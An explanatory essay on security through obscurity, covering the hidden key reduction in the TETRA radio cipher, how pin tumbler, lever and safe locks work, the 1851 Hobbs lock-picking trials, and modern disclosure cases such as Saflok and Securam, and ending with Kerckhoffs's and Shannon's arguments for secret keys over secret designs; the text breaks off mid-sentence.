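# Security through obscurity and published designs in locks, ciphers and AI safety claims

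## What a lock, a cipher and a secret design are

Security through obscurity is the practice of protecting something mainly by keeping secret how the protection works. Makers of locks, safes, ciphers and software have all done this, and many have told customers that the secrecy is a reason to trust the product. Locksmiths and cryptographers have argued against the practice since the nineteenth century. In their view, a secret design is harder to attack because the attacker must first find out how it works, but that difficulty is no evidence of how well the design would resist an attacker who already knows.

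TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a recent case. Most of the world's police forces use radios built to this European standard, as do armies, railways, pipelines and power grids. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed and published the standard in the 1990s but kept its four encryption algorithms secret. Only radio makers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could see them. In the 2023 *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Zetter suggested to Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, that the system owed its reputation to obscurity and not to anything a user could verify. He answered that obscurity is "also a way of maintaining security".

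By then three researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue had extracted the algorithms from a Motorola radio. One of them, TEA1, was advertised as having an 80-bit key but contained a hidden step that cut the key to 32 bits. The researchers could find such a key in less than a minute on a standard laptop. Murgatroyd would not call this a backdoor. He told Zetter that export rules had required the reduction, and that he assumed 32 bits had been enough 25 years earlier. When asked why nobody had told the users, he said that the algorithms were private. In November of that year ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish all the algorithms.

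### What a key does in a lock

A pin tumbler lock, the usual type in front doors and padlocks, has a metal cylinder called the plug, which must turn inside a fixed casing before the bolt will move. Five or six holes run down through the casing into the plug. Each hole holds a stack of two pins, a key pin below and a driver pin above, and a spring presses both down. Without a key, the driver pins lie across the edge of the plug and stop it from turning. The right key lifts every stack until the joint between its two pins lines up with that edge, and the plug can turn. A wrong key leaves at least one stack too low, so the driver pin still blocks the plug, or lifts it too high, so the key pin blocks it.

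A lever lock, common on European doors and safes, does the same job with flat plates called levers. Each lever has an opening called a gate, and a stump on the bolt can pass through only when all the gates line up. The key lifts each lever to its own height. The bolt stays blocked if any lever is lifted too high or too low, an idea that Robert Barron patented in Britain in 1778.

Picking works because no factory makes its parts perfectly alike. When the picker applies a light turning force to the plug, or pushes on the bolt of a lever lock, one pin or lever tends to bind before the others. The picker lifts that one until it sets, then feels for the next. A lock with five pins and ten possible heights for each has 10⁵, or 100,000, different keys, but somebody who can set the pins one at a time has to try at most 5 × 10 = 50 heights.

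The plug, the springs and the arrangement of the pin stacks are part of the design. They are the same in every copy of the lock, so a maker who finds a fault in them has to replace the locks. The key is the lengths of the pins and the matching cuts on a piece of brass. These differ from door to door, and a locksmith can change them by putting in new pins.

The key to a safe with a dial is a number that the owner remembers and can reset with a small tool. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) calculates how many such keys a lock effectively has. A dial with 100 marks and a three-number combination has a nominal million combinations, but the loosest lock that the common American standard allows has only about 51,200 that differ in practice, because the mechanism tolerates small dialling errors and part of the dial can't be used for the last number. Following one manufacturer's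 advice on choosing a "good" combination reduces this to 22,330. A motor attached to the dial can try every effective combination of most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend. The protection a key gives therefore depends on the lock's design, and the buyer of a secret design has to trust the maker's claims about it.

Some parts of a safe can serve as either part of the design or part of the key. Many safes contain relockers, devices that jam the bolts when they detect punching or drilling. In mass-produced safes their positions are predictable, and a burglar who knows them can drill elsewhere. Blaze notes that on some expensive models the positions may be random and different in each safe. Those positions work like a key, because learning them for one safe doesn't help with another.

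### What a key does in a cipher

A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. The method is called the algorithm, and the key is a small secret that the algorithm uses. For example, moving every letter three places along the alphabet turns LOCK into ORFN. The algorithm is "move every letter by a fixed number of places", and the key is three. Anyone who knows the algorithm can read the message by trying at most 25 keys.

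Modern ciphers keep the same division and make the attempts too many to carry out. The TETRA algorithms stretch a key into a long run of bits, the keystream, which the radio combines with the bits of the digitised speech:

c = p ⊕ k

Here p is one bit of plaintext, k one bit of keystream and c the ciphertext bit; ⊕ gives 0 when its two inputs are equal and 1 when they differ. A receiver with the same key produces the same keystream and recovers p by computing c ⊕ k. The design is the algorithm, which is built into every radio, and the key is a string of bits that the operator can replace.

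An 80-bit key allows 2⁸⁰ possibilities, about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A 32-bit key allows about 4.3 billion, which is some 280 trillion times fewer. TEA1 had the same defect as the loose safe dial, on a vastly larger scale, because its stated number of keys included many that worked identically.

Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883 that a military cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle. In a comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a CERIAS post by Eugene Spafford of Purdue University, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave a practical reason to rely on a secret key rather than a secret algorithm. One can calculate the odds that an attacker will guess a randomly chosen key, but not the odds that he will work out the algorithm, so nobody can tell whether that risk is small enough to accept.

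### Search cost and strength

The search effort for an attack is the time, money and skill needed to find it. The strength of a design is the effort the best possible attack takes when the attacker already knows the design. Keeping a mechanism secret can greatly increase the search effort without changing the design's strength.

Take two safes, each with a flaw that lets anyone who knows it open the door in ten minutes. The maker of one has published its mechanism, and a burglar who studies the drawings finds the flaw in eight hours. The other maker has kept the mechanism secret, so the burglar has to buy a safe, cut it open and experiment for 200 hours. If no quicker attack exists, both safes have a strength of ten minutes. A burglar who opens n safes of one model spends on each, on average,

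S/n + 10 minutes,

where S is the search cost in minutes. For a single safe the secret model costs him 200 hours and ten minutes, against eight hours and ten minutes for the published one, and the owner has good reason to be glad of the difference. Over a thousand safes the averages are 22 minutes and about ten and a half. If the burglar passes on what he has learned, the next thief pays the ten minutes and no search cost at all.

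Safe testers try to measure something close to strength. Blaze explains that their ratings look so poor because they use the best commercial equipment under laboratory conditions. The best categories of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body, are 15, 30 and 60 minutes. A container that the US government rates at zero minutes against force may still take an hour or longer to open in the field. Even so, Blaze warns against treating a rating as a guaranteed minimum, because somebody may later invent a better tool.

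Makers who defend secrecy often argue that it makes flaws harder to find. Murgatroyd's first defence of TEA1 was that an attacker would need to be an expert with fairly good equipment. In 2026 the scheduling-software company Cal.com withdrew its source code from public view. Pumfleet wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that the company did this because AI can now scan open code for flaws that once took a skilled hacker a lot of time to find. Open code, he wrote, is increasingly like handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault". If he is right, closing the code should slow attackers down, but it does not remove any flaws.

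### Three claims about secret designs

People who object to security through obscurity may have any of three claims in mind:

- Reliance: do not rely on a secret design.
- Publication: publish the design.
- Evidence: do not treat secrecy, or silence about flaws, as evidence of strength.

The argument against relying on a secret design concerns what happens when the secret gets out. Spafford borrows the word "brittle" for a cipher that depends on a hidden algorithm. Once an attacker discovers the algorithm, little or no protection is left, and the owner cannot fix the cipher the way he could replace a discovered key. The attacker may also keep the discovery quiet and go on using it.

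The case for publishing a design also assumes that friendly readers will find the flaws and get them repaired before hostile readers do too much damage with them. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argue that hiding weaknesses makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely. TETRA may support this only in part. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, repeats the usual explanation that its flaws stayed unknown because the algorithms were secret. That explanation fits TEA1, but Murgatroyd told Zetter that the other flaws were in the protocol, which ETSI had published, and had nothing to do with the algorithms. If so, those flaws were open to public inspection for a quarter of a century. Simson Garfinkel, Spafford's co-author, writes in a comment on Schneier's post that releasing code makes it safer only if people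 take the time to audit it and then get the flaws fixed.

The claim about evidence is that an outsider can infer little about a lock's strength from its maker's secrecy, since the makers of strong and weak locks can both decline to explain how they work. Réaumur complained in the eighteenth century that buyers usually notice only the outside of a lock, a passage Hobbs and Dodd reprinted in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* in 1853. Silence about attacks is hardly more informative when people who know of one have reasons to keep it secret. ETSI (2023) stated in July that it was not aware of any exploitation on operational networks. When Murgatroyd said much the same to Zetter, she replied that an intelligence agency would not tell him, and he agreed. Sometimes the maker causes the silence. In *Hacking Electronic Safes*, Schneier relays the account of two researchers, Omo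 and Rowley, who found two ways to open Securam locks but kept quiet for more than a year because the company threatened to sue.

One can accept the claims about reliance and evidence and still reject publication. A company might design its cipher to survive disclosure, hire outsiders to attack it with the full specification, and then keep the specification private because it expects more thieves than helpers to read it. Such a company does not rely on the secret, and its position is consistent as long as it doesn't cite the secrecy in its brochures. Zetter proposed something similar for TETRA, with independent researchers free to publish their findings while the algorithms stayed secret, and Murgatroyd called the idea "very valid". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) favours openness but also stops short of demanding that a maker disclose every detail.

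### The phrase and its meanings

Nobody knows for certain who coined "security through obscurity". The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, gives two conflicting stories. In one, the phrase first appeared in an online newsgroup during a campaign to make HP/Apollo fix security holes in its operating system. In the other, the programmers of ITS, a time-sharing system at MIT, coined it years earlier in opposition to the security-minded Multics project down the hall. They meant partly that by the time strangers worked out how to make trouble, they usually felt part of the community and no longer wanted to. They were also mocking their own obscure commands and poor documentation. Spafford takes some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity" through talks in 1990 and a 1991 textbook written with Garfinkel.

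In the Jargon File, "security through obscurity" is an insult to software vendors who leave holes unfixed and undocumented and trust that nobody will find them. Cryptographers more often mean hiding a whole design, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw in it. Hall and colleagues point out that the phrase sometimes refers only to obscurity as the main protection, rather than as one measure among many.

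Secrecy has respectable defenders when it is one measure among many. Hall and colleagues concede that a builder who uses the best measures available and then says nothing about them may give attackers more work. Spafford goes further, writing that obscurity works in many cases because it adds to an attacker's work and because the probing needed to get past it may reveal the attacker. He counts passwords as obscurity too, though a password is a key. But he rules out secrecy as the primary protection. The objection to relying on secrecy does not apply to a maker who follows that advice, since the other protections have to hold by themselves. However, a customer who hears only that the design is secret cannot tell whether the secrecy adds to those protections or replaces them.

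## Should weaknesses in locks be made public?

Lockmakers and their customers quarrelled in London in 1851 over whether someone who finds a way to open a lock should tell the public, thieves included. The quarrel began after an American locksmith opened two of the most trusted locks in Britain. It was about revealing weaknesses, since the designs of those locks were already public. Joseph Bramah patented his in 1785 and the Chubb firm patented its "detector lock" in 1818 (Churchill, 2015, *The spectacle of security*), and a German encyclopaedia of 1842 gave a dozen closely printed pages to Bramah's.

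### Hobbs opens the Chubb and Bramah locks

Chubb's lock was a lever lock with a detector, which caught any lever lifted too high and so showed the owner that somebody had tampered with the lock. In Bramah's lock, the key pushed a ring of sliders to different depths inside a cylinder. A Bramah padlock with 18 sliders had stood for decades in the firm's shop window in Piccadilly, beside a notice offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. The unclaimed prize was weak evidence of the lock's strength, because Churchill records only one attempt before 1851, by a mechanic who failed after a week in 1817.

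Alfred Charles Hobbs came to the Great Exhibition of 1851 to represent Day & Newell, an American firm that sold a rival lock. On 21 July he wrote to Chubb that he would try the next day to pick one of its locks, on a strong-room door in Westminster. Nobody from Chubb came. Eleven witnesses certified that he opened the six-lever lock in 25 minutes and locked it again with his instruments in seven. He did not disturb the lock's detector. The owner of the premises assured the witnesses that Hobbs had never had access to the keys. Chubb still disputed that he had picked the lock fairly.

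The Bramah trial was more formal. Three arbitrators (the engineer George Rennie, Professor Edward Cowper of King's College London and Dr J. R. Black of Kentucky) agreed to ensure fairness. The padlock sat between two boards so that Hobbs could reach only the keyhole and hasp, and he had the room to himself for up to thirty days. He had already taken wax impressions of the keyhole with the firm's permission. He started on 24 July and showed the arbitrators the open lock on 23 August, after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. Hobbs and Dodd add that he had set all the sliders by his fifth visit, but the tool for turning the barrel was too thin and slipped. On 30 August the arbitrators tried the true key, found that it still worked, and concluded that Hobbs had picked the lock without damaging it.

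Bramah paid the 200 guineas under protest. The firm complained that no arbitrator had watched Hobbs at work, and that he had screwed an apparatus to the boards that no burglar could have fixed to an iron door without discovery. He had also used several instruments, although the notice asked for one. The firm said publicly that his facilities were "such as no thief could ever possess". The Exhibition's own jury also doubted that picking a lock under such conditions proved it insecure. Hobbs and Dodd answered by citing a paper that Mr Chubb had presented in January 1851. In it, Chubb described how first-rate burglars watched a bank, bribed its servants and spared no time or ingenuity when the prize was large. This fairly answers the complaint about time, though Chubb's burglars copied keys and did not pick locks.

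The firm also complained that the padlock lacked later improvements. When its workmen took the lock apart after the award, they found it inferior in at least three respects to the locks the firm had made for years. The firm wrote in a letter of 1853 that the sliders were iron instead of steel, the keyhole was three times too large, and the barrel was about half the proper length, which halved the number of security notches. It said the padlock was nearly forty years old, though Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021) dates it to 1790. Hobbs rejected the complaint in a note that the safe-maker George Price printed in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* (1856). He maintained that the padlock matched, in every detail, the locks Bramah was then selling.

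If the firm was right, buyers of its newer locks had less to fear from Hobbs than the newspapers suggested. But the firm had been using a lock with the old faults as its advertisement, and anyone who still relied on such a lock had good reason to want to know about the faults.

Bramah refitted the padlock and renewed the challenge. Hobbs said the new version contained a trap that would jam the lock against everything except a perfectly clean true key. Hobbs and Dodd wrote that the firm withdrew the challenge once somebody applied to take it up. The firm denied this. It said the lock had stayed in the window for four months and was removed to be rid of "impertinent applications of men and boys".

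Hobbs argued about terms in much the same way when his own side's locks were opened. The key to a small Day & Newell lock had six movable parts, which could be arranged in 720 ways. A workman named Jeremiah Smith copied the key and tried arrangements until one opened the lock, which took him six hours and 55 minutes. Hobbs denied that this was picking. In 1854 John Goater, Chubb's foreman, publicly picked a lock that Hobbs had made. Hobbs replied that it was a cheap model and that he had already disclosed and corrected the flaw.

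### The argument of 1853

Hobbs supplied materials for the *Rudimentary Treatise* and corrected its proofs, George Dodd put the text together, and Charles Tomlinson edited it. Before starting, Tomlinson asked Cowper, one of the Bramah arbitrators, whether he should explain the defects of English locks to general readers, and Cowper strongly encouraged him to do so. Neither Cowper nor Hobbs was neutral, since Cowper had already ruled in Hobbs's favour and Hobbs was in the lock trade. Still, Tomlinson had his publisher invite both English firms to describe their improvements, and he printed their answers in full.

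The book's first chapter answers "well-meaning persons" who feared that open discussion would teach people to be dishonest. The answer has four premises:

- Thieves already know how to pick locks, and knew it long before locksmiths discussed the matter.
- Honest owners do not know, and cannot protect themselves until they do.
- Discussion stimulates curiosity, and curiosity leads to better locks.
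- Any harm that publicity does is smaller than the good.

Hobbs and Dodd compare publicizing weaknesses in locks to exposing the adulteration of London milk. They say the exposure taught buyers to be careful, and that milkmen already knew all about the fraud, though timid people had feared the exposure would teach it to them.

If every thief already knew the weaknesses of every lock, publishing them would do no harm. If only some thieves know them, the harm depends on how much the others learn from publication and how quickly owners can respond.

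### What thieves already knew

Some people knew how to pick a Bramah lock long before Hobbs arrived. About twenty years earlier, a Mr Ainger described in a lecture at the Royal Institution a man who advertised in the newspapers that he would open Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys. The man could do it "almost with certainty". Ainger explained the method again in his article on locks for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Spectator reported in January 1852 that Hobbs had told a London audience he practised picking very little and knew of more expert pickers.

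Price reprinted a remark from *Fraser's Magazine* of November 1852 that the *Britannica* had explained how to pick both Bramah's and Chubb's locks nearly twenty years before, though "very few people did know, fortunately for our safes and strong boxes". The magazine added that Hobbs had now taught the method to every lock-picker in England who had the tools and dexterity for it. Evidently, a method can stay in print for nearly two decades without reaching most of the people who would misuse it.

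Elsewhere in his book, Price says the method first became publicly known in Britain on 30 June 1851, when Paul Hodge read a paper on American locks. Both dates may be defensible, since Ainger illustrated the principle with an imaginary arrangement of bolts, while the printed report of Hodge's paper included drawings of the tools.

The best objection to the premise that thieves already know a lock's weaknesses is that some thieves know much more than others. An expert who has already found a weakness learns nothing from a book that describes it, but the book saves every other thief the search. Hobbs and Dodd seem to have accepted this in practice. They describe a lock by E. B. Denison and mention an extra part that guards against one way of making a false key, which "for obvious reasons, it is not advisable to publish". They would have had no reason to withhold this if thieves already knew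 everything.

In the 1850s a thief also needed practice. Bramah's manager claimed that Hobbs's best workman had failed to pick an ordinary three-inch Bramah box lock, and that another man had failed with a cellar lock after working on it in the evenings for twelve months. These are the firm's own stories, but they fit the magazine's proviso about tools and fingers, and they suggest that publishing a picking method was less dangerous than critics feared. This is less reassuring for electronic locks, because a programmer can sometimes turn a difficult attack into a tool that anyone can use.

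### What owners could do with the knowledge

The premise about honest owners is the best supported of the four. Churchill points out that Victorian buyers had no guarantee, before paying, that a lock would work as promised. Advertisements often exaggerated, and buyers could not tell from seeing a lock on a shop counter how it would hold up under attack. Public contests at least let someone other than the maker handle the lock.

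Knowing about a weakness does not give the owner a better lock. The older warded locks, which rely on fixed obstructions, were easy to bypass with a simple hook, and by the late eighteenth century people increasingly thought them inadequate. But they remained widespread throughout the nineteenth century, especially in homes, because they were far cheaper than better locks. Even people who could afford good locks did not always welcome the information. The Victorian Web's *A Gazetteer of Lock and Key Makers* relates that some bankers called Price's treatise "The Burglars' Bible" because of its detailed diagrams. Locksmiths made the same complaint in 2003, when Blaze published a weakness in master-keyed locks.

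The bankers had a point. An owner needs to know that a particular lock fails, roughly how much time and skill it takes to open, and what he can buy or change instead. He does not need diagrams, though a locksmith who wants to repair the design needs to know the method. Hobbs and Dodd do not distinguish between publishing that a lock fails and publishing how to open it. Their milk comparison obscures this difference, since a buyer can be on guard against watered milk without learning how to water it convincingly.

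If the finder of a weakness withholds the method, though, others have to take the finder's word for it. The Bramah firm complained that the trial had deprived it of "some good scientific results" because nobody had seen the most important instruments in use. It offered the second 200 guineas partly so that it could watch somebody open the lock and learn how to prevent it.

### Whether discussion improved the locks

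There is good evidence that attacks led to better designs in some cases. After the man with the newspaper advertisement began opening Bramah locks, an employee named Russell cut false notches in the sliders, which made it harder for a picker to tell when a slider had reached the right depth. Ainger says Russell devised this within days or weeks. Hobbs still picked a Bramah lock in 1851, but the notches made it much harder. In America, Newell of Day & Newell picked a competitor's lock and then his own, which led him to invent the model that Hobbs brought to London. A locksmith named Garbutt examined its parts and kept a similar lock to study, but failed to pick the test lock in thirty days.

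Chubb's response suggests that a public defeat can lead a lockmaker to admit and address a weakness when printed criticism has not. About fifteen years before the controversy, an encyclopaedia article had suggested that the detector might guide a picker by showing him how high to lift the levers. In its statement to Tomlinson, Chubb admitted that this objection "holds good to a certain extent" for the original locks, and described a change to the levers meant to remove it. The statement also described three new locks.

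It is much less clear whether the general standard of locks rose. Hobbs and Dodd doubted that Chubb's new locks were an improvement. In 1853 the Society of Arts gave its medal and ten guineas to a lock by H. J. Saxby, and Hobbs picked it in three minutes. Price saw a great many patents after 1851 but conceded that "little of real merit" might have come of them. Churchill, who worked mainly from the Chubb company's archive, concludes that the contests improved designs less than many makers and observers had hoped. He explains the contests largely as marketing, with each firm trying to show that only its own lock was unpickable. Rivals had good reason to look for faults, but also to dispute the rules whenever they lost. The premise is therefore stronger as a claim that discussion can improve locks than as a prediction that it will.

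### Locks that are already on doors

Hobbs and Dodd argue that discussion leads to invention, which helps people who are about to buy a lock. They do not consider people who already own one. For those owners, the harm starts when the weakness becomes public, but they benefit only when they repair or replace the lock, which may stay on a door for decades.

A small calculation shows what the last premise requires. Suppose that thieves exploit a flaw on any given lock with yearly probability r before publication and r′ afterwards. Publication prompts the owners of M locks to replace them at once, while N locks stay as they are. Break-ins fall in the following year only if

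N × r′ < (M + N) × r, or equivalently r′/r < 1 + M/N.

If a quarter of the owners replace their locks, M/N is one third, and publication reduces break-ins only if it raises the risk to the remaining locks by less than a third. If every thief already knows the flaw, r′ equals r and publication helps as soon as a single owner acts. If hardly any thief knows it, r is close to zero and publication will almost certainly cause harm in the first year. Publication may still be right in the long run, because a thief may find the flaw later and the maker may keep selling the faulty lock until then. Nobody in 1853 had figures for any of these quantities, so the claim that the good outweighs the harm was a guess.

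Coordinated disclosure is meant to improve these odds. The finder tells the maker first, then tells the public after a delay for repair. Owners can replace or update some locks before r rises, and a finder who also withholds the method may keep r′ down afterwards. Hobbs gave Chubb one day's notice of the Westminster trial, and by then Hodge had already explained the method to a public meeting.

### Saflok hotel locks

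The Unsaflok disclosure concerned dormakaba's Saflok keycard locks. Seven researchers found that a single pair of forged keycards could open every room in a hotel. According to Zeus News' *Unsaflok*, which reproduces the researchers' account, the weakness affected over three million locks in more than 13,000 properties and 131 countries. The researchers told dormakaba in September 2022 and the public in March 2024, but still withheld their full proof of concept.

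They met the company at least 14 times during those 18 months, according to ASIS International's *Security Vulnerability Allows Attackers Unlock Hotel Rooms*. Hotels began upgrading in November 2023 and had updated or replaced 36 per cent of the locks by the time of the announcement, leaving about 1.9 million doors vulnerable. The work is slow because staff have to update or replace each lock individually, according to Dark Reading's *Millions of Hotel Rooms Worldwide Vulnerable to Door Lock Exploit*, and hotels must also reissue the keycards.

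Coordinated disclosure is unlikely to get much better conditions than these, since the maker cooperated and its customers were businesses it could contact directly. Even so, most of the repairs had still not been made after a year and a half. The case also gives little support to the idea that thieves already know about a lock's weaknesses before they are published. Saflok locks had been on the market for 36 years, according to Dark Reading, and a team of specialists identified the flaws in 2022. Someone may have found them earlier and kept quiet, but there is no sign that hotel burglars in general knew about them.

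The public warning let hotel guests take precautions, which private notice to the maker could not do. Guests don't choose the locks on their rooms and can't inspect them, so they can protect themselves only if someone tells them of the weakness. By withholding the full proof of concept, the researchers could warn guests without giving thieves a finished tool.

The March 2024 share appears to be the latest published. At the pace of roughly the first four months, about nine percentage points a month, hotels would have finished before the end of 2024, but the remaining hotels may well have been slower. The official record of the flaw is INCIBE's *CVE-2024-29916* (2024), which the Spanish cybersecurity institute last modified in April 2026. It describes systems without the November 2023 update as vulnerable but does not include a count of them.

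### Securam safe locks

Mark Omo and James Rowley, the researchers whom Securam threatened to sue, also went to the maker first, in the spring of 2024. They had planned to speak about its electronic safe locks at that year's DEF CON, a hackers' conference. Schneier quotes a company representative's reply that if they went public, "We will refer this matter to our counsel for trade libel." They waited to go public until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, gave them free legal help. They presented the work at DEF CON in 2025 under the title *Cash, Drugs, and Guns*.

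The delay did little for people who already owned the locks. Schneier reports in *Entries Tagged "locks"* that Securam said it would update its locks by the end of 2025 but had no plans to patch those already sold. Owners who want to be rid of the flaw therefore have to replace the lock. No public report seems to confirm that the updated models arrived on time or that the company has changed its mind about the old ones. The locks are approved for safes that hold money, medicines and guns, and owners in Europe use them too, according to Grunwald in *Safe locks from SecuRam*.

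Omo said that one of the attacks worked "with no specialized hardware". The Victorian proviso about tools and fingers gives safe owners little protection against such an attack, which is a strong reason to withhold the details. The two researchers withheld them, and said they were taking care not to help others repeat the attacks. There was less reason to stay silent about the risk for longer. No repair was on the way, so owners could reduce their risk only by learning about it, and new customers would have gone on buying the same locks.

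A lockmaker had taken legal action over a lock-picking claim before. In 1854 Goater, Chubb's foreman, picked a lock made by a man named Parnell in front of a crowd at the Crystal Palace in Sydenham. Parnell claimed that someone had tampered with the lock and, according to Churchill, won a libel case against Goater.

### Proven Industries

Published accounts of the third recent case mention no period of private notice. Proven Industries, a Florida lockmaker, posted a video boasting that its $130 trailer lock could survive anything. VICE's *This Lock Company Tried Suing a Guy for Picking Its Lock* recounts that the YouTuber Trevor McNally responded by opening the lock on camera with little effort. McNally had 3.65 million subscribers, according to Locksmith Journal's *McNallyOfficial Sued by Proven Industries For Lock Bypass Video!*.

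Proven's lawyers sent copyright takedown notices, and McNally responded with more videos of himself opening the company's locks. The company then sued him in federal court on eight claims. According to Futurism's *Shimmy Shimmy Ya*, these included copyright infringement and "defamation by implication", which Proven needed because McNally did not speak in the original video. Locksmith Journal's *Can Proven Industries Repair the McNally Damage?* reports that the case did not go in the company's favor and that lock-picking enthusiasts had lost all trust in Proven.

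McNally's video showed buyers that the lock could fail quickly, which the company's advertising had not. It also showed the method to anyone who watched, including people who had never thought of stealing a trailer. A warning without the method would have served owners better, though far fewer of them might have seen or believed it. Proven sold its lock to the public and could hardly write to every buyer the way dormakaba could write to hotels, so a popular video may have been the only warning many owners were likely to get.

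## Why the key should be secret and the design need not be

An army that uses a cipher has to plan for a worse leak than a published lock-picking method, because the enemy may capture both the apparatus and the officer who carries it. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught German in Paris, argued that an army should be able to lose every part of its cipher system except the key and still keep its messages private.

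### Ciphers for a whole army

In 1883 the French army still gave ciphers, with rare exceptions, only to its commanders-in-chief. General Lewal, a former head of the army's staff college, wanted every general, regimental chief and post commander to have one. The telegraph made this need more urgent. Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, explains that messengers had carried enciphered dispatches since the Renaissance, and armies had needed to protect only a single message. With the telegraph, an army had to protect a communication system with many users of different ranks.

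France had also lost a war in 1870. Kerckhoffs cited German obituaries of Captain Max Hering, who had discovered a French telegraph cable in the Seine that year. He thought they showed how much the besiegers of Paris had gained because the army inside lacked a secure cipher for writing to the generals in the provinces. He was unsure, though, how far to believe the journalists.

The War Ministry's own cipher was no better. One Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch arrived from a French military attaché while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to read the dispatch without it, and the officer succeeded within hours. Kerckhoffs remarks that it was fortunate the officer was the minister's son.

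He set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely:

1. The system must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble.
3. Correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it when they like.
4. The system must work for telegrams.
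5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs wrote that everyone accepted the last three requirements, but that some disputed the others. Some authorities held that a wartime order matters for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that a message from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it may matter for much longer. An enemy who has solved one dispatch can also immediately read every later one in the same key.

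### What the second requirement asks for

Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the material part of a system, not the key. The material part includes the tables, dictionaries or machines that officers need to use the system. At the time, the French army used a codebook, a dictionary that gives a number for each word or phrase. If an enemy obtained a copy, they could look up the numbers, and the army would have to compile a new codebook and deliver it to everyone.

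He argued that even without traitors, an army could lose a secret system held by too many people in any engagement in which one of them took part. Suppose that each copy of a codebook has a 1 in 100 chance of falling into enemy hands in a given month. With three copies, the chance that the enemy gets none of them that month is 0.99³, or 97 per cent. With 200 copies, it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The need for secrecy therefore restricted ciphers to the commanders-in-chief, which was his main complaint about the systems of his day.

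A system can satisfy the second requirement without being published. A general could lock the drawings in a safe and still meet it, provided their theft would do no harm. Guillot makes this point too, and adds that armies still keep their methods secret.

Later in the same chapter, however, Kerckhoffs urged the ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He argued that officers who had studied cryptography and learned to break ciphers would avoid the mistakes that reveal keys. This is an argument for training officers, which a ministry could do with other ciphers while keeping its own secret.

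Kerckhoffs did not always follow his own advice. Guillot points out that in the second instalment of the article, Kerckhoffs announces a new cipher that meets all the requirements, then says that propriety forbids further details. He also concluded that a military cipher's value is inversely proportional to the secrecy it needs. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a cipher that moves every letter three places needs no secrecy about its method and is still worthless. A better test is the motto he took from the seventeenth-century writer Du Carlet, that a cipher is good only if its own inventor cannot break it. The inventor knows the whole design, so he can stand in for a fully informed enemy.

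### Shannon's assumption

Mathematicians have a further reason to suppose that the enemy knows the design. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), defined a cipher as a set of reversible transformations, one for each key:

E = TᵢM

Here M is the message, E the enciphered message and i the key, which the sender chooses with probability pᵢ. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole set of transformations and all the probabilities, and lacks only the key. Petitcolas (2023) gives the usual short form of this assumption in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, "the enemy knows the system", which cryptographers call Shannon's maxim.

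Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the design because this kept the problem mathematically tractable. A proof of security must show how little the enemy learns from an intercepted message, so it must specify what he knew beforehand. The sender can state the exact odds of each key, but Felten pointed out that the sender can't state the odds that the enemy will work out the design.

A one-letter message shows how such a proof works. The sender moves the letter along the alphabet by a random shift from 0 to 25, each with probability 1/26. Whatever the original letter M was, exactly one of the 26 shifts turns it into the intercepted letter E. The chance of seeing E is therefore 1/26 for every possible M, and also 1/26 overall. By Bayes' rule,

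P(M given E) = P(M) × (1/26) ÷ (1/26) = P(M).

Intercepting the encrypted letter does not help the enemy guess the original, a condition Shannon called perfect secrecy. The proof assumes that the enemy already knows the full method, so a leak of the method cannot invalidate it.

Shifting every letter of a word by the same amount destroys the protection. ORFN could then stand for only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, and LOCK is the only English word among those 26. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Kerckhoffs had thought that no cipher could be mathematically unbreakable if the enemy might have the system. Shannon's result implies that a cipher can be unbreakable even when the enemy knows its design, but not when its key is short enough to memorise.

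Shannon treated the choice of system as part of the key to answer the objection that real enemies often don't know which system they face. Suppose the enemy considers 1,000 designs equally likely. If he has to try every key under each of them, the search takes 1,000 times longer. Adding ten random bits to the key would have about the same effect, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The designer can usually add ten bits easily, and can replace them later.

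This answer does not cover a wholly new design that the enemy has never considered, because he cannot assign it a probability. For that case, Shannon argued that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe. The assumption is also realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system.

### What makes a key a good secret

Guillot reduces the second requirement to keeping secret whatever is easiest to change if it gets out. By that rule, the key should be the secret, because if the algorithm leaks, the maker has to develop another, test it and install it in every device. A leaked key also usually harms only one user.

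These advantages depend on users having different keys and changing them. Gantmann and Akhawe write in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget that the third requirement demands replaceable keys. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on during a long campaign. Armies later changed keys on a schedule, as the Germans did with their daily Enigma settings, but a unit that is cut off may not receive the new key.

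A random key also has a guessing cost that anyone can compute. If there are N equally likely keys and the attacker tries them one by one, the right key is equally likely to turn up at any position from 1 to N. The average number of trials is

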